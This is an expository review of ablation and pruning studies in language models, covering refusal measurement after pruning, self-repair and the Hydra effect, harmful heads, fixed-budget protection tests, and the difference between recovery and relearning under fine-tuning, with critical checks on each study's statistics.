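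According to *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers often measure refusal by searching for standard phrases. This can mistake incoherence for compliance, since a model that can't put together an apology will seem to have stopped refusing. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* checked its phrase-matching against human labels for 240 responses, including some from pruned models, and the two agreed on 92%. That makes gross miscounting of refusals unlikely, but it doesn't show how many of the responses not counted as refusals were usable answers.

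*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruned models often kept the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but gave vague or evasive content. Phrase-matching would count these responses as compliance, but a judge who rated their content would not.

It's safer to sort responses to both harmful requests and similar harmless ones into refusals, answers with real content, and empty or incoherent text. Suppose an intact model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 40. After pruning, it refuses 60, answers 10 and produces nonsense for 30. Its rate of harmful answers has fallen from 40% to 10%, but it refuses no more often than before.

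## Flat, rising and reversing curves

If a model's score barely changes over the first 20% of removals, the removed components may still have been doing something that the test doesn't measure. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads that looked redundant when judged by predictions of ordinary text, and word-for-word reproduction of memorised passages fell by 44–94% across three models and two benchmarks.

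The removed components may also have had opposing effects. In GPT-2 small, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference in the sentences about Mary and John. The heads that copy the right name add 3.58, and a group of opposing heads subtracts 2.09. A step that removes some of each can leave the score unchanged. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found similar near-cancellation in Pythia models that had to infer a rule from examples.

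A curve may also stay flat because the rest of the model made up for the pruned components. This self-repair is the best-studied reason a flat stretch can mislead.

### How researchers found self-repair

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over the task of choosing a name after the main heads were removed. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the same behaviour occurs in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it.

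The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

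After a replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response.

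If a component contributed 1.0 but 70% of the loss from removing it were repaired, it would produce a step of only 0.3 on a curve. A ranking based on removing components one at a time would then place it below an unrepaired component that contributed 0.4.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, typically over a million tokens, in several families of models. They define

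self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head added.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The average can therefore stay flat even when many predictions get better and many get worse.

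Some of this repair involves no other component. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the removal,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. The ratio also depends on how the head is removed. On the tokens where one Pythia head contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the head's output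 was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with an average and 100% when it was set to zero.

Rescaling multiplies every token's score by nearly the same factor. It can therefore raise a graded score, but it does little to improve accuracy, which depends only on which token ranks first.

Other repair comes from later neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair at any one token, but the neurons usually differed from text to text. In one Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

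### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Such a neuron has an activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. An ablation sets the activation to some value v, which Ahmad and colleagues convert into a dose:

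λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between a(x) and a(x′), and Δ is the difference a(x′) − a(x). A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and averages 3.8 over the whole dataset. The midpoint between the two activations is 4.

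| Statement | Δ | Dose from zeroing (v = 0) | Dose from averaging (v = 3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −4 | 2 × 4 / −4 = −2 | 2 × 0.2 / −4 = −0.1 |
| False | +4 | 2 × 4 / 4 = +2 | 2 × 0.2 / 4 = +0.1 |

Zeroing this neuron doubles its signal on the false statement, and both doubles and reverses it on the true one. Averaging nearly removes the signal, but only because the two activations are far apart. If they were 4.1 and 3.9, the same average would give the true statement a dose of −2. In the real models, some doses from averaging were as far as 5.1 from zero.

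Later components then respond according to a simple rule:

E = own + γλ

E is how much a later component supports the model's verdict. Ahmad and colleagues measured it by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how much the verdict weakened. "Own" is the support that doesn't depend on the ablated neuron, and γ is the strength and direction of the component's response to that neuron's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If its own support is −0.2 and its γ is −0.5, it contributes −0.7 in the intact model and −0.2 at a dose of 0. This 0.5 drop in opposition looks like repair, even though the component's own support and γ haven't changed.

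Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later "directions", most of them single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They report that 68 followed the law, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were "relays" with a positive γ. They fitted each line to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the responses at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later name-choosing heads also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

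The count of 68 is limited evidence for a straight-line response, because a direction needed a slope reliably different from zero to be included, and such a slope doesn't prove that the response is a straight line. The two extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would have predicted them well. The response levels off outside the range from −1 to +1, so the law doesn't cover the zero ablation in the table above. The main experiment used a single true-or-false task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues can't rule out genuine backups, which do nothing until another component is missing.

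A sparsity curve can stay flat after the removal of a component that had been contributing, either because a backup component takes over its function or because a component that had been counteracting it now does so less.

### How much damage a flat curve can hide

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put numbers on the hidden damage. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, and split the resulting fall in the logit difference into parts:

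H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the measured fall in the score. The other three terms measure repair. R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model already favours. B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of rescaling.

After losing heads that had directly contributed 0.5 to its score, the 410-million-parameter model made up 0.55, so its score rose slightly. The 12-billion-parameter model made up only 0.12, so its score fell by 0.38. The smaller model's curve would look flat or even rise a little, although both models had lost the same direct contribution.

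Gupta and colleagues then prevented much of the repair by holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs. With about 0.8 removed, the smallest model had gained 0.07 when the other heads were free to respond, but it lost 0.73 when those heads were held fixed. The largest model's loss grew from 0.58 to 1.02, so its other heads had also been compensating, but less successfully.

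Part of the difference is that the small model has more opposition to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 from the logit difference, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. (Even this opposition can have a backup. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that when one such head is missing from GPT-2 small, another often does more of the same work.)

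A flat stretch in a small model's curve is therefore poor evidence that removing the same kind of head from a larger model would be safe. But the trend comes from one task and mostly from targeted removals. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of the eligible heads, repair didn't change steadily with model size.

### When removal raises the score

A curve can rise because the removed component was working against the right answer. Examples include Held and Yang's harmful heads in Chinese tagging and the opposing heads that Wang calls "cancellers". Removing cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and rule type. The same heads could support the right answer in another task.

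In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters each. For each of four tasks, they zeroed every head individually, kept the ten most promising, and tried all 165 pairs and triples of those ten. They then tested the best set on new questions, in case it had scored well by chance.

Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% with at most three heads removed. On 1,000 questions, that gain is about seven standard errors. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on a programming test could easily be noise. Still, if removal made no difference and the 12 results were independent, accuracy would rise in all 12 by chance only about once in 4,000 times.

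Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible reason why training would leave a harmful head in place. Their small mathematical model has two tasks that share an input U, which is always +1 or −1. Task A should ignore U, and task B should multiply it by a. If both tasks have to use the same multiplier, the best compromise is a/2, which leaves an average squared error of a²/4 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head changes the multiplier to zero, so the error on task A disappears, the error on task B rises to a², and the average error over the two tasks doubles.

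They don't claim that this explains the gains in real language models. If it does, each gain should come with a loss on some other task, which is easy to test.

The mix of test questions can also produce a rise. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) tests Java code-completion models with selected heads zeroed, using 1,000 predictions that had originally been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. Zeroing a small number of heads gave a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions on the task of predicting the end of a line. Zeroing several hundred made performance collapse, whereas removing heads at random caused a gradual decline.

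An equal mix of right and wrong predictions makes any change look better, because the wrong ones can only improve. Suppose the net gain of 271 came from correcting 400 wrong predictions and spoiling 129 right ones. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates applied to 1,000 ordinary predictions would correct 80 and spoil 103, a net loss of 23.

It's also unclear whether the selected heads were harmful, because zeroing the heads most strongly associated with correct predictions raised the score, as did zeroing those most strongly associated with incorrect ones.

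### When heavier pruning looks better

Some curves, oddly, fall and then partly recover as more components are removed. An example appears among the twelve versions of GPT-2 small that Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned without retraining. The table shows how often each version preferred the right name in 300 sentences. The intact model did so 94.8% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

| What they removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
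|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| Neurons, at random | 35.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Heads, by weight size | 51.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Heads, at random | 36.4% | 31.0% | 41.6% |

In the first row, the lightest pruning scores worst because the model strongly preferred the wrong name. Removing more neurons weakened that preference, and the average logit difference went from −2.48 to −1.32 and then to −0.69. The scores improved because the answers moved closer to chance, even as the model deteriorated and its perplexity rose from 74.6 to 262 and then to 18,934.

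All the name-copying heads were still there at 30%, with their weights unchanged. But one of the main ones now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one, and the heads' combined contribution to the logit difference had fallen from 3.58 to −1.10. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of neurons that had supplied information the heads need to find the right name. The heads copied the wrong name when some of that information was gone, and barely distinguished between the two names when most of it was gone.

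They present this as damage that accuracy obscures, which isn't convincing. With 300 two-way choices, the standard error at chance is 2.9 points, so 17.7% is about 11 standard errors below chance. The sentences come from 15 templates, so the true error is probably larger, but it would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion. A score that far below chance already indicates that the model systematically prefers the wrong answer. Looking at the heads helped explain why, which accuracy can't do.

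Their point about perplexity is better supported. This model had better perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random, even though the second model's logit difference was much less distorted, at −0.71.

But the comparison uses only one random seed. The seed matters little for the 17.7%, because ranking neurons by weight size gives the same neurons every time. However, another draw of random heads might have had a perplexity below 74.6.

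A more serious problem is that the paper contradicts itself about which neurons were removed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka write in their methods that they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but they explain their results by saying that this kind of pruning mostly removes the largest neurons. The accuracies may well be correct either way, but they can't support a claim about what large or small neurons do until someone checks the code.

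The ranking also covered the whole model, while the random removals took an equal share from every layer. The difference between the first two rows of the table could therefore come partly from which layers lost the most neurons.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the test on a task where GPT-2 has to complete a date range with a later year. Removing neurons by weight size again turned the logit difference negative, but accuracy was 0.2% at 30% sparsity and 0.0% at 50% and 70%. The different scoring probably explains why accuracy didn't recover. A broken model scores close to zero if its top prediction has to be a valid year, and accuracy can recover towards 50% only on a test with two options.

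### Checks for each shape

One check on a flat stretch is to compare the fall in score with the sum of the direct contributions that the removed components made in the intact model. If they contributed 0.5 and the score fell by 0.05, something made up the difference. Repeating the removal while holding later components at their normal outputs should then expose the loss. A small sum doesn't prove that the components did nothing, because an early head may work entirely through later ones. Another useful check is to look for backups with the method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which searches for components whose removal does much more damage after the first batch is removed.

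When removing components raises performance, the rise needs to be confirmed on fresh questions, with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. Removing random sets of components of the same size shows whether almost any removal would have helped. Replacing the components' outputs with their averages instead of zeros helps to rule out a gain caused by rescaling. If the rise persists, tests on other tasks can show what the model lost.

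When a curve reverses, it helps to plot the signed logit difference alongside the loss on ordinary text. If a negative logit difference rises towards zero while the loss keeps growing, the model is drifting towards random guessing. Testing more sparsity levels before the low point can show where the model began to favour the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested no levels between the intact model and 30% sparsity, a gap of about 11,000 neurons. It would also help to score the same sentences by whether the right name is the model's top choice among all tokens, because a broken model can't get half of them right by chance.

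## Testing the diagnosis by protecting components and by retraining

If restoring an attention head recovers a pruned model's performance, removing that head probably contributed to the drop. In a new pruning run that never removes this head, performance should then hold at the same sparsity, while it should still drop there in a run that instead protects an ordinary head of the same size.

### Protecting components at a fixed budget

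The two runs have to remove the same number of components as the original one. Sparing a head without removing another leaves a larger model, which will usually score better whichever head it keeps. So each run skips the protected components and removes the next ones in the ranking instead. If R is the original set of removed components, T the protected ones and X their replacements, the result is

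change in score = [f(R∖T) − f(R)] − [f(R∖T) − f((R∖T) ∪ X)]

which is the gain from keeping T minus the cost of losing X. Measuring f(R∖T) as well takes one extra evaluation and separates the two. Otherwise, a critical component among the replacements could hide the benefit of protection.

In the earlier example with heads A to H, removing 48 heads left a score of 40, and C and F caused most of the last drop. Keeping C and F raises the score to 84. If removing two other heads in their place lowers the score by 3 points, the protected model scores 81. Protecting A and B instead raises the score only to 42, and the same 3-point loss brings it down to 39, so the drop still occurs at the same point.

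The control heads must be ones that the original run had already removed by that point. Protecting a head that would have survived anyway changes nothing, so using one as a control would make any real effect look impressive.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the model needs C and F in particular, since protecting their backups, P and Q, would also give 81.

A component can also fail the test and still be critical, because protecting it doesn't protect its inputs. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of GPT-2 small's neurons by weight size, the backup heads for choosing a name stayed in place but pushed towards the wrong name slightly more strongly than they had pushed towards the right one before pruning. Protecting heads couldn't have prevented this, so it's worth checking that a protected component still produces roughly its normal output before concluding that it doesn't matter.

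### A single head in Gemma

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, came across an unusually clear case in Google's Gemma-7B, which has 448 heads. They removed a random quarter of the heads in every layer and measured the increase in loss on web text. Loss rose by about 113 to 233 when the removed heads included head 12 of the first layer, and mostly by 0.4 to 8.1 when they did not.

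Every random selection removed the same number of heads from each layer, so keeping head 12 meant removing another head from its layer. The comparison therefore tests the effect of protecting head 12 without changing the number of heads removed. Removing head 12 alone raised loss by 79.78, compared with 1.68 for the next most damaging head. When Mudarisov and colleagues protected head 12 in every run, Gemma's curves returned to the same scale as the other models' curves.

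Random guessing among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. This shows that head 12 is critical to core capability, but it is little evidence about any particular skill.

One such head can also distort a random baseline. At 25% sparsity, each random selection has a one-in-four chance of removing head 12, so the average over five selections depends mainly on how many of them removed it. Plotting the selections separately would show two groups, those that removed the head and those that kept it.

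### Sparing two layers of Llama 2

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, Marini (2026) protected whole layers of Llama 2 7B from semi-structured pruning. This pruning sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a pattern that Nvidia chips can process quickly. A pruned layer loses half its weights but no complete head or neuron, so the thesis tests how well layers tolerate damage rather than the effect of removing them.

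Marini ranked the layers by approximate Shapley values, using perplexity as the measure of performance. For each layer, the method tried every combination of pruned and intact layers within a window of five, with the rest of the model intact. This took 32 × 2⁵ = 1,024 evaluations. Marini then pruned the layers by weight size, one layer at a time, starting with the lowest Shapley value. The intact model's perplexity was 5.47.

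| Layers spared (numbered 0–31) | Weights removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 37.76 |
| 31 | 48.4% | 15.82 |
| 1 and 31 | 46.9% | 11.70 |
| 0 and 1 | 46.9% | 16.08 |
| 2 and 3 | 46.9% | 16.47 |

Sparing layers 1 and 31 cut perplexity by about two-thirds and prevented 61% of the damage as measured by average loss. But this model also kept more of its weights, and Marini didn't test random pairs. The other two pairs in the table were the last layers left under two other rankings, and sparing either pair cut perplexity by more than half. The table therefore supports layers 1 and 31 as the best of three promising pairs, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary pair would have helped.

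An appendix to the thesis comes closer to a fixed-budget test. Marini removed 50% of the individual weights each time, but took fewer from layers with high Shapley values and more from the others. When weights were chosen by size, perplexity was 16.03 with equal shares removed from every layer and 9.85 with the best unequal split. With Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, perplexity was 6.78 either way. So in this model, protecting important layers helped only with the cruder method of choosing weights.

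Pruning layer 31, the last layer, by weight size after all the others raised perplexity from 15.82 to 37.76. Pruning it with Wanda at the same stage lowered perplexity from 12.19 to 11.55. Both methods removed half of the layer's weights, so the harm depended on which weights they removed. The success of sparing layer 31 is therefore evidence that pruning by weight size is a bad way to prune this layer, but not that any damage to it is disastrous.

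### Regrowing part of a collapsed network

BRIDGE, whose rule for finding the start of a collapse appeared earlier, approaches the problem from the other side. Liu and colleagues prune a network past its collapse and then put a small part of it back:

1. They compare each layer's output with its output in the intact network, mainly using a measure of image similarity, and pick out the most altered layers.
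2. A controller, trained by trial and error, decides how much to restore in each of these layers.
3. Within a layer, a gradient-based score decides which weights or channels return. (A channel is a whole unit in an image network.)
4. The restored weights start at zero, and the network trains again.

They compare the result with an ordinarily pruned network at the same sparsity. In the main experiments, accuracy improved by up to 1.49 percentage points when they pruned single weights and by up to 4.77 when they pruned whole units. All the results come from image classifiers (four convolutional networks and one transformer), so they may not carry over to language models.

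In EfficientNetB0, a compact image classifier, ordinary pruning to 99.33% sparsity left an accuracy of 83.71%. Restoring a fixed proportion at random, as a control, gave 82.93%. Restoring a fixed proportion by the gradient score gave 84.78%, and the full method, BRIDGE, gave 85.05%. The choice of what to restore clearly mattered, although the controller added little in this case. The smallest gains are less certain, because Liu and colleagues kept the best of many trials and don't mention a separate set of images for choosing it.

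A layer's output may change because pruning damaged the layer itself or because it received damaged input from an earlier one, so the most altered layer can come after the one that caused the problem. A stricter test would restore the most altered layer's original weights without any training, then restore the same number of weights in a less altered layer for comparison.

BRIDGE never restores the original weights, so its success shows that a network can learn to perform better with extra capacity in those places, but not that the original components were critical.

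### Two meanings of "critical"

A little notation sharpens the earlier distinction between components that matter while the rest of the network stays fixed and those that matter even after it has adapted. Let f_B(S) be the score after a fixed amount of training, B, with the set S missing throughout. The importance of component c is then

f_B(∅) − f_B({c})

With no retraining, this is the effect of removing c from the original trained network. With enough retraining, the effect should shrink to almost nothing for nearly any single head or neuron, because one could train a new model without that component. Anyone who claims that an ability requires a component therefore needs to state how much retraining, and on what data, failed to restore the ability.

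Researchers need the value without training to understand how the existing model works. If they want to remove a dangerous ability permanently, they also need the value with training, because another user might retrain the model.

### How fine-tuning changed the neuron-pruning curves

Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their four pruned Qwen2.5 models using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. They had pruned these models by removing the neurons least selective for mathematics or code. They trained the mathematics models on about 7,500 GSM8K problems and the code models on 7,000 programming requests, with two passes through the data. The table shows the results with about 35% of neurons removed.

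| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 94.47% | 57.85% | 73.84% | 44% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.00% | 22.37% | 51.25% | 47% |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.37% | 43.29% | 68.29% | 59% |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.80% | 6.71% | 31.10% | 43% |

Siam and colleagues measure recovery as a percentage of the pruned model's score, which makes the most damaged models look the most recoverable. By that measure, the smaller code model gained 363% and the larger mathematics model 28%, but both recovered almost the same share of what they had lost.

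Fine-tuning also shrank the clearest bend in the larger mathematics model's curve, at 25% sparsity, from −11.38 to −3.26 points. The remaining bend could easily be noise, since its standard error is about 2.4 points if the errors are independent. The sharp drop therefore wasn't a fixed limit on what a model without those neurons could do.

Much of the improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers. At 30% sparsity, fine-tuning reduced the share of problems with endless output from 99.7% to 22.8%, while accuracy rose from 68.69% to 80.59%. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) also found that training on instruction-following worked well for recovery, and suggests that pruned models may lose both knowledge and the ability to respond coherently.

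In the smaller code model, fine-tuning changed the order of the sparsity levels:

| Neurons removed | HumanEval problems solved, pruned | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5.71% | 78 of 164 | 80 of 164 |
| 10.00% | 74 of 164 | 83 of 164 |
| 15.71% | 63 of 164 | 84 of 164 |

Siam and colleagues conclude that moderately pruned models can sometimes outperform lightly pruned ones after fine-tuning. But this result depends on three or four problems in a single run, which is far too few to establish a difference.

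After fine-tuning, all three models ended up near 50%, well below the intact model's 62.80%. The lightly pruned model regained only 2 of the 25 problems it had lost. Missing neurons can't easily explain this, because the model at 15.71% lacked the same neurons and more, yet did at least as well. The fine-tuning itself may have held the scores down, perhaps because its examples differed from the test. A score for an intact model after the same fine-tuning would have settled the question, but Siam and colleagues don't report one.

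### Telling recovery from relearning

A retrained model may perform well because it has regained access to an ability it still had, or because it has relearned that ability in other components. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found evidence of relearning. They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to recognise names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons that ranked highest for place names. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining brought it back to 0.915.

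When Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining, those that responded most to place names tended to be in earlier layers than before, and had often originally responded to similar words. But the ranking only measures which neurons respond to place names, and the retrained model may not have depended on them. In DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, random pruning did more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so a high rank didn't guarantee that a neuron was important.

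Siam and colleagues' fine-tuning could have worked in a similar way. They deleted the pruned neurons, so fine-tuning couldn't restore them. But the added matrices affected attention and the remaining neurons in every layer, so the model could have relearned mathematics in many places. If pruning only sets weights to zero, retraining also has to keep them at zero, or the missing components may return.

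Retraining can raise a pruned model's score by repairing the damage from pruning or by improving the model in ways unrelated to pruning. Giving the unpruned model the same extra training separates these effects. One of Lo and colleagues' GPT-2-type models had an F1 score of 0.434 before pruning and 0.507 after pruning and eight passes of retraining over the data. The extra training could account for the whole gain, because the original model had trained for only three passes.

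*Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) has a design that goes further. It concerns models that process pictures and discards parts of the picture instead of components, but the same comparisons work here:

| Training | Tested intact | Tested pruned |
|---|---|---|
| None | | A |
| While intact | D | B |
| While pruned | | C |

The full gap then splits into three parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

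B − A is the benefit of the training data alone, C − B is the benefit of adapting to the missing parts, and D − C is the loss that remains. For the smaller code model at 15.71% sparsity, A is 38.41% and C is 51.22%, but B and D are unknown. The pruned model would have recovered almost completely if D were 53%, but would still be about 19 points short if D were 70%.

Testing a retrained model on other tasks helps show what it learned. If training on GSM8K restores GSM8K scores but not scores on differently worded mathematics problems, the model has probably relearned that kind of problem rather than regained a general ability. If training on ordinary instructions that contain no mathematics restores the mathematics score, much of the ability was probably still present and the model had trouble expressing it.

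The most direct check is to ablate the retrained model afresh, with a new ranking and a new curve, because the old ranking may no longer apply. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* found that the highest- and lowest-ranked weights tended to keep their places after pruning, but less so as more weights were removed. The same ablations should be run on the original model and on the unpruned model that received equal training. If removing a head is harmless in both of those models but ruins the retrained pruned model, that head has probably taken over work that the missing components used to do.
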